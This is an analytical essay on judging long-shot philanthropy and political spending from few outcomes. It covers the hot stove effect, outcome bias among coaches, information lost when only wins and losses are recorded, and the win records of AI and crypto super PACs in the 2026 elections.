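A funder's stated success rate can be tested if it makes enough bets. Across 100 independent grants, the probability of four or fewer hits is 2.4% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 44% if each has a 5% chance. A count that low would therefore be about 18 times as probable at the 5% rate, which is strong evidence for that rate over 10%. But the funder has to say beforehand what rate it expects and what counts as a hit, and then report on every grant. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often the approach pays off and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Wildeford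 summarized the policy as one under which 90% of grants have no impact, but the funder had said only that it was willing to make bets that risky, without forecasting how many would fail.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated statement of the policy, is more cautious than the original. Coefficient Giving expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. The update lists three successes, including early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also lists disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed funding was never authorized. It doesn't give the number of grants these examples were drawn from, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

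Two of Coefficient Giving's stated practices answer part of the complaint. Its staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts over time, and it says it won't back a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Forecasts for hundreds of grants, most of them less extreme than one in ten, would show fairly quickly whether the staff are calibrated. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", which is a reason to lower its long-shot estimates before any results come in.

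Forecasters can sometimes estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, used forecasts of the vote in each state to estimate the probability that one person's vote would decide a US presidential election. They got about 1 in 10 million for a close national election such as 1992. Although there is no record of tied elections to check that number against, the state forecasts behind it can be checked. Grantmakers can similarly forecast a grant's intermediate stages, which happen more often than hits do.

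The other way to tell good long shots from bad ones is to look at how the funder chose them. The 2016 essay asked whether there was any "principled way to distinguish between good and bad giving", and a reviewer could check most of what it suggests on the day of the grant. It suggests estimating how much good the project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it would do if it were misguided, and finding out whether other funders turned it down for good reasons. Ideally, the staff member proposing the grant has already considered every objection their boss can raise.

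The essay acknowledged that nobody had validated this list against past hits. It also said that the funder didn't expect to be able to fully justify its decisions in writing, and that it would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since the best ideas might come from its own circle. Both policies can be defended, but they make it hard for an outsider to judge the decision, and an outsider can learn little about its quality from the results of long shots.

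The complaint is right about some claims. If a funder says that each grant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, about 3,000 grants would have to fail before the odds reached 20 to 1 that the grants were worthless. No funder will see that many results. Anyone who accepts the claim is relying on the argument for it, and the funder should say so.

### The hot stove effect

A group stops collecting results on a strategy when the results are bad, and this distorts what it learns. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. A group eventually notices the losses from an overrated strategy it keeps using, but once it drops an underrated strategy, it gets no more results that could correct the mistake.

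The 40-against-20 example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a group starts at 50% confidence, updates perfectly after every result, and drops the strategy once its confidence falls below 40%. Two losses at the start would lower its confidence to 36%, so it would drop the strategy. If the strategy is poor, the group has an 86% chance of dropping it within nine contests and is certain to drop it eventually. If the strategy is good, the group still has about a 50% chance of dropping it within nine contests and a 57% chance of dropping it eventually. Groups that dropped a good strategy this way would correctly remember that it had done badly for them.

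Denrell shows that the bias remains even if a bad start makes people try something less often rather than give up completely. In one of his examples, the true average payoff is zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected average over all 12 is 1/6, because the ten new results dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, the expected average over all three is −2/3. With payoffs that typically vary by about 1, the final average is below zero 59% of the time. A funder that shrinks a program after a weak first year, planning to expand it again if the numbers improve, faces the same bias.

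Denrell proves that, under standard assumptions, most people who apply Bayes' rule perfectly will still end up underrating an option if they sample it more after good results. The average estimate is unbiased, because a minority who had good luck and kept sampling rate the option highly enough to offset the rest. If 20 safety groups had each tried the same decent strategy, most could sincerely report that it was worse than they had hoped.

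Denrell and March found that the effect works against both risky and novel options, which are the most likely to produce an awful first result or to have no earlier record to set against it. They also found that organizations that learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are less subject to the effect and more willing to try risky things, but they also stick longer with options that really are bad.

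### When to try again

Trying again after a bad start is worthwhile because the next result could change what the group does later. Suppose that each contest costs $2 million, that a win is worth $8 million to the group, and, for simplicity, that it would never win without the campaign. The good strategy then gains $1.2 million per contest on average (0.4 × $8 million − $2 million), and the poor one loses $400,000. The group breaks even on average if it is 25% confident that its strategy is good. After three straight losses its confidence should be 30%, so the next contest is still worth fighting. Rules such as "stop after two losses" or "stop when the strategy is more likely poor than good" would make the group quit too early.

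After four straight losses, the group's confidence is 24% and the next contest has an expected cost of about $15,000. That contest may still be worthwhile, because the group has about a 25% chance of winning, and a win would raise its confidence to 39% and make each further contest worth about $220,000. Even if only one more contest follows, that chance is worth about $55,000 (25% of $220,000), which is more than the $15,000 cost. If the group is about to close down or the election rules are about to change, the information is useless and the group should stop.

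*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study in the journal Organization Science, modeled organizations choosing repeatedly among 100 options that each produced only successes or failures. The best performers moved their estimate of an option only a tenth of the way toward each new result, and always chose the option that currently looked best. They ended up about 21% below what the best option would have earned. The fastest learners, which replaced their estimate with the latest result each time, ended up about 32% below. The slow learners tried only seven or eight options and were more likely to get stuck on mediocre ones, but once they found a good option they almost never abandoned it after a bad run.

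The simulated organizations had 100 rounds, more than most safety groups will ever get, and could survive losing any of them. Slow learning is also only a partial remedy when there is a safe option to retreat to. In the model from *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, learners could get trapped in the safe option after a few poor results from the risky one if they strongly favored whichever option looked best or put a lot of weight on recent results.

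Sometimes another try risks too much, whatever the group might learn from it. Twain's cat gave up very little by avoiding cold stoves, and if it couldn't tell cold stoves from hot ones, its rule was sensible. A group shouldn't repeat a bet if another failure would use up most of its budget, end its access to the legislators it depends on, or help an AI company do something dangerous. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own policy goal. In such cases, a low estimate may well be wrong and never get corrected, and the group should accept that.

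A group that has given up on a type of advertisement can still follow the races where its allies or opponents run it, which takes almost no resources. But people don't make full use of such information. In an experiment reported in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw the results of the options they hadn't chosen were still slow to move to one that had improved. In the second part of the task, they picked the better option 52% of the time, compared with 64% when the change had been for the worse. So a group that drops a strategy should write down what evidence would bring it back and set a date to look for that evidence.

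## What the margin of a win or loss adds

Elections and legislative votes produce a margin as well as a winner. The margin is how far the result was from the line between winning and losing. In an election, it is the gap in percentage points between a candidate and the strongest rival. A group that updates on the margin usually learns more from each contest, and sometimes learns the opposite of what the win or loss alone suggests.

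### A rule for updating on margins

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) models a football coach who has two game plans and doesn't know which one suits the team. The team's performance in a game, P, is its score minus the opponent's, so the team wins if P is above zero. P averages h points with the right plan and a lower number, l, with the wrong one. Because of luck, P varies around these averages, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (roughly, how far a typical game lands from the average).

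The coach wants to win, but should update on P rather than on the win. The likelihood ratio in favor of the current plan being the right one is

exp[(h − l) × (P − (h + l)/2) ÷ σ²]

The ratio is 1 when performance is halfway between the two averages, and it rises smoothly as performance improves, with no jump at a margin of zero. A one-point win and a one-point loss should therefore leave the coach with nearly the same opinion of the plan.

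The coach should switch plans once the other plan is more likely to be the right one. If p is the coach's confidence in the current plan before the game, that happens when performance falls below

(h + l)/2 + [σ² ÷ (h − l)] × ln[(1 − p) ÷ p]

Suppose the right plan wins by three points on average, the wrong one loses by three, and the standard deviation is 13 points, which is close to the real figure for professional football results measured against the betting market's forecast. A coach who is 70% confident that the current plan is right should keep it after any loss of less than about 24 points. A one-point loss should lower that confidence to 69%, and a one-point win should raise it to 71%. Only a coach who started at 50% should keep the plan after any win and drop it after any loss.

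Lefgren and colleagues model outcome bias as double counting. A biased coach first updates correctly on the margin, which already includes everything the game revealed, and then updates again on the result, multiplying the odds by an extra factor after a win or dividing them by the same factor after a loss. If that factor is 2, a coach who was 60% confident in the plan ends up at 76% after a one-point win and at 42% after a one-point loss. The coach keeps the plan in the first case and drops it in the second, although the games differed by only two points. With that factor, any coach who starts out between one-third and two-thirds confident will keep the plan after every win and drop it after every loss, whatever the margin.

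### What coaches do instead

Lefgren and colleagues tested the model on 5,661 games from 25 seasons of the National Football League (NFL). They measured a team's game plan by the share of its attacking plays that were passes rather than runs. If a coach sticks with a plan, a team that passes more than average one week should do the same the next.

After games decided by six points or less, the winners won their next game only 1.8 percentage points more often than the losers did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the coaches acted as if the result mattered. A team that passed ten percentage points more than average passed about 2.5 percentage points more than average the following week if it had narrowly won, but only about 1.5 if it had narrowly lost.

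Coaches also reacted to results that carried no information about the plan. When a team loses by the seven points that the betting market predicted, its coach has no reason to change anything. Yet coaches responded about as strongly to the expected part of a result as to the surprising part. In close games, a touchdown the defense allowed affected the offensive plan about as much as a touchdown the offense failed to score.

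The effect of a close result depended heavily on the team's record. Lefgren and colleagues estimate that teams with a perfect record stuck with their plans about as much after a narrow loss as after a narrow win. Teams that had lost every earlier game kept about a third of their departure from the average after a narrow win and none of it after a narrow loss. That fits the model, in which a confident coach can make the same mistake as everyone else without their confidence ever dropping below 50%. Safety groups with poor records are therefore the most likely to abandon a plan over a difference of a few percentage points.

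The share of passes is an imperfect measure of a plan, because teams that fall behind late in a game pass more to catch up. A basketball team's starting line-up is a better measure, since the coach picks it before the game. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015), the published version of the research, used professional basketball and reached the same conclusion. According to *The Blame Game*, one researcher's account in Behavioral Scientist, coaches in more than 20,000 games were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

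The basketball study also had a good measure of pure luck in opponents' free-throw accuracy, which a coach has almost no influence over and the betting market can't predict. In one game in 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws while the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24, and Detroit lost by six points. This kind of luck should not affect a coach's later choice of line-up, but it had a small effect: coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their line-up for the next game when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%.

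In their published article, *Replication* (2023), Meier, Flepp and Franck confirmed the finding for men's professional basketball and also found the bias in the top women's league, college basketball and the NFL. They concluded in their working paper that the bias has weakened over time, but in the published article they limited that conclusion to "some instances".

Owners fire coaches who lose, so coaches may change their line-ups after a loss to show that they are doing something, rather than because they misread the evidence. That motive can't explain a laboratory experiment by Rebecca Ratner and Kenneth Herbst, described by Lefgren and colleagues, because the students in it had no owner to impress. They chose between two investments, and most picked the one that clearly had the higher expected return. When they could choose again, 23% of those who had received a bad return switched to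 the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had received a good return.

### How much information a win-loss record loses

Suppose a campaign tactic adds the same small amount to the margin in every race, and that margins follow a bell curve. A researcher who records only wins and losses keeps this share of the information about the tactic's effect:

φ(z)² ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance of winning, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point z that cuts off a share p of its area. The formula gives its highest value, 2/π or about 64%, in an even race, and more information is lost as races become more lopsided.

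| Chance of winning | Information that a win-loss record keeps | Win-loss results needed to match 100 margins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 30% | 58% | 174 |
| 20% | 49% | 204 |
| 10% | 34% | 292 |
| 5% | 22% | 447 |

Groups that back long shots have the most to gain from looking at margins. A group learns little when a candidate with a 5% chance loses, because the loss was almost certain, but it learns a lot if the candidate loses by 3 points instead of the expected 13.

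Margins still don't solve the problem of too few trials. Detecting a rise in win probability from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 races of each kind with wins and losses alone, and still takes about 960 with margins. Larger effects take fewer races to detect. If results typically miss the forecast by eight points and the spending adds five, a researcher would need about 70 races of each kind with wins and losses alone, or about 40 with margins.

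Medical researchers lose information in the same way when they measure something like blood pressure and then report only how many patients "responded". *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, a post by Erik on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a study of 21,435 randomized medical trials that Erik did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two-thirds of the trials had a yes-or-no outcome and the rest had a numerical one. The yes-or-no trials had more participants on average, but their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were statistically significant. The three statisticians concluded that researchers try to make up for the weaker data with larger samples, but don't make them large enough. The comparison covers different trials of different treatments, so it can't isolate the effect of yes-or-no outcomes as neatly as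 the formula does.

One reader of the post gave a medical example that resembles a narrow win. Doctors test for acute pancreatitis by measuring an enzyme in the blood, with a cutoff of 300 units. Taken together, results above the cutoff have a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of the disease. But a result of 301 has a ratio close to 1, while a result of 3,000 has a much higher one. A doctor who knows only that the test was "positive" has to use the ratio of about 9 in both cases.

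The margin of a win or loss is useful data for estimating how much a strategy raises the chance of winning. It makes sense to choose strategies by that chance, since a candidate who loses by one point has no vote in Congress, but the estimate should still use the margin. Another reader compared this to a track coach who makes a yes-or-no decision about each runner but still wants a stopwatch that shows seconds.

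A better objection is that a treatment or a campaign strategy can change how much results vary without changing their average. If an underdog expects to lose by six points and the margin has a standard deviation of eight, the chance of winning is 23%. A risky strategy that raises the standard deviation to 12 without changing the average increases that chance to 31%. Someone who compared average margins would conclude that the strategy did nothing. A group that takes such gambles on purpose should look at the spread of its margins as well as their average.

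### The New York primary of June 2026

The most expensive test of AI money in the 2026 primaries was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, made AI regulation central to his campaign. His main opponent was a fellow state legislator, Micah Lasher. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Lasher had once worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him.

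Lasher beat Bores 39.04% to 35.01% in the unofficial election-night count, with 94% of ballot scanners reporting, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.79%.

Nobody had a reliable forecast to compare this with. In March, each side's super PACs gave a poll to the news site Transformer, which reported both in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The poll from Public First, the pro-regulation network, had Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. The poll from Leading the Future, the industry-side network, had Schlossberg at 23%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%. A third poll, for the candidate George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. Contrary to all three polls, prediction markets had Lasher as a strong favorite.

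Those polls also came before most of the spending. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and a pro-regulation group had spent about $600,000 for him. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.2 million against him. Fortune (2026) reported on June 17 that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for Bores, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million.

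Reports after the primary agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million, but they differ on the spending for Bores. NOTUS puts it at roughly $13 million, counting only the Public First network, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts it at $19 million, counting all super PACs that favor AI regulation. Larsen's pledge could account for more than half of the $6 million gap.

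AI groups supporting Bores outspent those opposing him by more than two to one, but he lost. A Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent another $10 million to help his main rival, Lasher. Together with the attack ads, that brought spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, almost as much as the $19 million spent for Bores. People who cite the race as proof that AI safety money can't win elections are leaving out the Bloomberg-backed spending.

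Lasher, who won the seat, also supports AI safety law. Axios reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, and that he told the two big AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his "cues from either of you".

The size of the stakes is hard to judge. If the $19 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, which would be an impressive effect, it was worth spending only if the donors valued having Bores in the seat instead of Lasher at more than about $85 million. His AI votes alone could hardly justify that figure, because Lasher would probably vote the same way. The stronger argument for the spending is the message it sent to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that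 Leading the Future wanted politicians who push regulation without the industry's input to expect attacks, while Public First wanted them to expect help. On that view, the effect of the spending depends on what other legislators concluded, which the vote count doesn't measure.

### What the loss was worth as evidence

Suppose the best forecast was that Bores would lose by six points without the $19 million, and that such forecasts are typically off by eight points. Suppose also that the spending either added five points to his margin or had no effect. These numbers are illustrative, since no source provides a forecast of the race without the money.

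If the spending worked, Bores was expected to lose by one point on average, and his chance of losing was 55%. If it did nothing, he was expected to lose by six, and his chance of losing was 77%. The loss alone gives a likelihood ratio of 0.55 ÷ 0.77 = 0.71, which lowers a donor's confidence that the spending worked from 50% to 42%.

In this example, considering the margin removes nearly all of the apparent evidence against the spending. Bores lost by 4.0 points, and the halfway point between the two predictions is a loss of 3.5, so his result was almost equally likely under either hypothesis. The formula from the coaching model gives a ratio of 0.96, which lowers confidence from 50% to 49%.

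The table shows what other results would have meant under the same assumptions.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the spending worked, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Win, margin unknown | 1.99 | 67% |
| Win by 5 points | 1.94 | 66% |
| Win by 1 point | 1.42 | 59% |
| Loss by 1 point | 1.22 | 55% |
| Loss by 4 points | 0.96 | 49% |
| Loss by 12 points | 0.51 | 34% |
| Loss by 20 points | 0.28 | 22% |
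| Loss, margin unknown | 0.71 | 42% |

A one-point loss would have beaten the forecast by five points, so it would have been evidence in favor of the spending and nearly as encouraging as a one-point win. People who count wins would have called only the win a success.

Leading the Future should be just as cautious about taking credit. Suppose its attack ads either cost Bores five points or did nothing, and that he would have lost by one point on average without them. Knowing only that he lost would raise the group's confidence that the ads worked from 50% to 58%, but knowing the margin as well would raise it only to 51%. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that the ads had backfired. He said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but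 Bores also gained name recognition, a large advertising budget and months of campaigning over the same period.

These calculations depend heavily on the forecast. If the right forecast without the $19 million was a 12-point loss, losing by four points was a good result, and confidence in the spending should rise from 50% to 61%. If the right forecast was a tie, confidence should fall to 38%. Choosing a different forecast can change the verdict more than any plausible recount could. Supporters of the spending will be tempted to remember the race as hopeless, and critics to remember it as winnable.

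A group that is unsure about the forecast should also update less. If the six-point figure could easily be off by six points, the two sources of error combine to a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 8² + 6²). A 20-point loss would then lower confidence from 50% to 30%, instead of 22%. For the actual four-point loss, the ratio moves from 0.96 to 0.97, which makes very weak evidence slightly weaker.

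In March, Public First's poll had Bores one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had him five points ahead, with both candidates far behind Schlossberg, who ended up with less than 11% of the vote. The attack ads were already running, so these polls didn't measure a race without AI money. The margin between the top two in a crowded primary also depends on where the other candidates' supporters go. An ad that moved voters from Bores to Schlossberg would have reduced Bores's margin against Lasher by half as much as one that moved the same number to Lasher.

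### When the margin misleads

The coaching model assumes that the margin reflects only performance and luck. This is reasonable for football, where a losing team keeps trying to score, but less so when people can see the result coming and change what they do. Donors, for instance, often stop giving to a campaign that looks lost, which makes the loss bigger.

Votes in Congress are a clear example. Each year Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, picks 20 to 30 key votes. Between 1975 and 1998, presidents won about 60% of the key votes on which they took a position. But they won 26 of the 34 House votes decided by six votes or fewer, and in the Senate they won 15 by a single vote and lost three by a single vote. Their median margin in the House was 50 votes when they won and 69 when they lost. In sports, by contrast, a team that wins 60% of its games usually wins big more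 often than it loses big.

The likely reason is that party leaders collect promises like "I'll vote with you if you need me." A legislator whose constituents oppose a bill may agree to support it only if their vote would decide the result. If the count is close, the leader calls in the promises and the bill narrowly passes. If the bill is going to fail, the leader releases these legislators from their promises, and what would have been a narrow loss becomes a large one. In 1994, for example, President Clinton's side lost a House vote on a crime bill by 15 votes, after several members who had been willing to help if needed saw that it would fail and voted no.

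Sam Rayburn, a long-serving Speaker of the House, is said to have seated members who would vote with him if needed in the front row during a vote on offshore oil in the 1950s, so that a doorkeeper could signal whether he needed them. One of them counted 13 others waiting for the same signal. In 1995, a coalition that wanted to keep funding the B-2 bomber won 213 to 210. One of its leaders, Norm Dicks, warned opponents not to take comfort from the margin because he had six or seven more votes in reserve.

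Some of the pattern may have other causes. Leaders can keep a bill off the floor if they expect to lose narrowly, and Congressional Quarterly is more likely to pick close votes. But members do change their behavior once they know the result. In 1990, the House voted on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning, which needed a two-thirds majority and was opposed by the Democratic leadership. Among Democrats, 28% of those who voted before opponents had the 144 votes needed to block the amendment supported it, compared with 73% of those who voted afterwards. The final count of 254 to 177 made the amendment look more popular in the House than it had been while the result was in doubt.

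Legislative margins therefore have to be read differently from election margins. A narrow win may have been safer than it looks, and a lopsided loss may have been close until shortly before the vote. The best evidence of how close a group came is often the leaders' private count from the day before the vote, if they are willing to share it. Some decisions, such as the governor's veto of California's SB 1047, have no margin.

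The Senate's vote on state AI laws in July 2025 is an extreme case. In May, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep some form of it in the Senate's version of the bill, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans who objected. On June 29, the two agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws on subjects such as children's online safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate approved her amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

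The count understates how many senators wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Cruz plainly did, and two days earlier he had a deal that might have kept the moratorium in the bill. Once that deal collapsed, senators who favored the moratorium had little to gain from a recorded vote for a losing and unpopular cause. A lopsided count was likely whether the Senate firmly supported state AI laws or was closely divided, so its likelihood ratio between those two possibilities isn't far from 1. The moratorium's failure is real evidence about its support, but the 48 or so votes beyond a bare majority add very little.

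The executive branch soon pursued the same goal. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Axios describes Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah as an early target of the administration's campaign against state regulation. An advocacy group that concluded from the 99-to-1 vote that the fight was over, and moved its staff to other work, would have been unprepared for the order less than six months later.

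## Win records and the choice of contests

Political groups publish their win rates but rarely the margins of the races they enter. After the 2026 midterms, a spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White, who runs a tracker of crypto and AI money in US elections, counted 84 wins in 92 races and split the races by difficulty. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and in 10 of the 18 competitive races.

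Ten wins in 18 is 56%. Adding 74 near-certain wins raises the rate to 91% without any improvement in Fairshake's campaigning. Such wins are also cheap. By White's figures, crypto super PACs spent $10.4 million on general-election favorites in 31 safe or likely seats, about $335,000 each. They spent $69.5 million, almost $10 million each, on seven competitive or long-shot general-election races that they lost. White calls the spending on favorites a "back the winners" strategy and thinks it is meant partly to reward loyal politicians and partly to pad the record.

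Giving money to a sure winner can still be a good decision if the donor wants a grateful member of Congress. But then the donor should judge the donation by what that member does in office rather than by the win, which would have happened without the money.

White also measures the record by dollars spent and finds that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. This measure gives little weight to cheap wins in safe seats, but it depends heavily on a few expensive races. Three general-election losses account for $58.6 million, most of it in the Ohio Senate race.

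### Expected wins

A fairer test compares a group's wins with its expected wins, the sum of its candidates' prior win probabilities. Suppose each of Fairshake's 74 favorites had a 97% chance and each of the 18 competitive candidates had a 50% chance. The expected number of wins is then

74 × 0.97 + 18 × 0.50 = 80.8

Fairshake won 84 races, 3.2 more than expected. If the races are independent, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the races, where p is the probability of a win in each race. That is about 2.6 here, so Fairshake finished 1.2 standard deviations above expectations. A group with no special skill would do at least that well about one time in seven.

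The odds in this example are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If each favorite had a 99% chance, the gap would shrink to 0.8 standard deviations, and if each had a 95% chance, it would grow to 1.7. The result also depends on the odds in the competitive races. White, in *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean", and a candidate in a "Lean" race may be well ahead. If Fairshake's 18 candidates had averaged a 60% chance, ten wins would have been slightly fewer than expected. A group can avoid arguing about the odds afterwards by setting them before the vote, based on how often candidates in each rating category have won past elections.

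Even rough odds can show when a win record is padded with easy contests. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives odds for 39 of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase. Of these, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and another five had at least 75%. Those 32 alone could be expected to win at least 28 races.

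### The AI networks

Both AI networks had won nearly all their decided races by early summer. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and won all but Alex Bores's.

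Both groups could win more than 90% of their races because they mostly entered different ones. If they had always opposed each other, their win rates would have added up to 100%. If Leading the Future had backed a candidate with a 97% chance of winning in each of its 26 decided primaries, its expected number of wins would have been 25.2, almost exactly what it got.

In the fall, the AI super PAC networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, but $21.3 million of that went to one New York race, which Bores lost. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).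 Crypto money went mostly to close races. According to White's tracker, 82% of the two industries' combined general-election money went to competitive races, largely because of Ohio, so the combined figure doesn't describe either industry well.

Sources differ on how many competitive races Leading the Future entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one, the South Carolina Senate race, where the network's candidate, Darline Graham, lost. Gage counts three losses by adding House races in Montana and North Carolina. White lists the network's $509,000 in the North Carolina race as primary spending, and the candidate it backed, Laurie Buckhout, won that primary. Gage also lists a win for the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th district separately from the network's safe seats. Leading the Future's record is 0 for 1, 0 for 3 or 1 for 4, depending on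 which races are counted.

Public First reportedly won 10 of the 17 congressional races in which it backed a candidate. If all 17 were toss-ups, that is 1.5 more wins than expected. If six were safe seats with a 97% chance of winning and the other eleven were toss-ups, it is 1.3 fewer than expected. The table applies the same test to each group, treating races as independent. The last row covers Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, the two committees hostile to AI-industry money. The press credited them with 11 wins out of 11, but both targeted the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so they had only ten separate targets.

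| Record | Assumed odds | Expected wins | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, 84 of 92 | 97% in 74 races, 50% in 18 | 80.8 | +1.2 |
| Fairshake, competitive races only, 10 of 18 | 50% | 9 | +0.5 |
| Leading the Future, 0 of 3 | 50% | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Public First, 10 of 17 | 50% | 8.5 | +0.7 |
| Public First, 10 of 17 | 97% in six races, 50% in 11 | 11.3 | −0.8 |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, 10 of 10 | 50% | 5 | +3.2 |

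The groups don't use any of these numbers when they describe their own success. Leading the Future told reporters it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, said "We showed our might", and the network called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That describes its opponents' losses, but most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost, and supporting both parties was central to its plan. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic", which a count of wins can't confirm. Any of these goals may be reasonable, but a group that names its goal after the election can choose one it has already met.

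### One swing, many races

Only the 10-for-10 record in the table looks impressive, but most of the apparent evidence disappears when the races aren't treated as independent. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans. If their races had been independent coin flips, the chance of all nine losing would have been 1 in 512.

Now suppose that forecasts of a race are typically off by seven points for local reasons and by four points because of a national error that affects every race in the same direction, for a typical combined error of about eight points. All nine Republicans in toss-up races would then lose about one time in 31. If each of their opponents were instead a 65% favorite, which is plausible for a year that everyone expected to be good for Democrats, all nine would lose about one time in ten.

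A national error of four points is realistic. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, reports that the country voted slightly over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Under the same assumptions, a group that backs the same party in nine toss-ups gets roughly as much information about its typical win rate as it would from four independent races.

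Party predicted whether the AI networks' candidates won better than anything else about them. Gage names 13 candidates whom the networks backed in notable general-election races. Leading the Future backed Moskowitz and three Republicans who lost, and Public First backed the other nine. All five Democrats won, and all eight Republicans lost except Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted 12 of the 13 results from party alone.

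How much the swing affected a group's win record depended on which party the group bet on. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, while pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The skeptics were therefore betting almost entirely against Republicans, and the swing happened to favor that bet. A slate split evenly between the parties is a better test of a group's judgment, because a swing that hurts its Republican candidates also helps its Democratic ones. For the same reason, the swing distorts Public First's overall record less than its record with either party alone.

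The Bench, a Democratic organization that recruits and supports candidates, had a similar record with a different strategy. The day after the election, it reported that 15 of its 16 candidates had won or were leading. *RE* (2026), its memo to supporters, counts Adam Hamilton's win in the Kansas Senate race, which is also in Tomorrow Together's record because Hamilton beat one of its targets. The Bench credits good candidates, and Tomorrow Together's supporters can credit the attack on AI money. Both groups had nearly perfect records in the same wave, so those records don't show which explanation is right, or whether either is.

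The memo also says that The Bench's candidates ran as much as 42 points ahead of the 2024 results. Those figures include the national swing, so a better comparison is with other Democrats running in similar places in 2026. The Bench says its candidates outperformed those Democrats too, but it had chosen its candidates for their promise, so some of the difference would probably have existed without its help.

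Yglesias, who raised money for a slate of moderate Democrats, handled this better. Most of his candidates won, but he told his donors that this was due to a very strong year for the party and that they should account for the four-point surprise when judging his choices. He asked them to treat the Senate races in Iowa and Alaska as the close contests they had appeared to be at the time of the donations.

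### Winning a race and causing the win

Adjusting for difficulty shows whether a group's candidates did better than expected, but not whether the group contributed to their results. A blogger who was good at spotting underrated candidates could pick ones who beat expectations every year without spending anything to help them.

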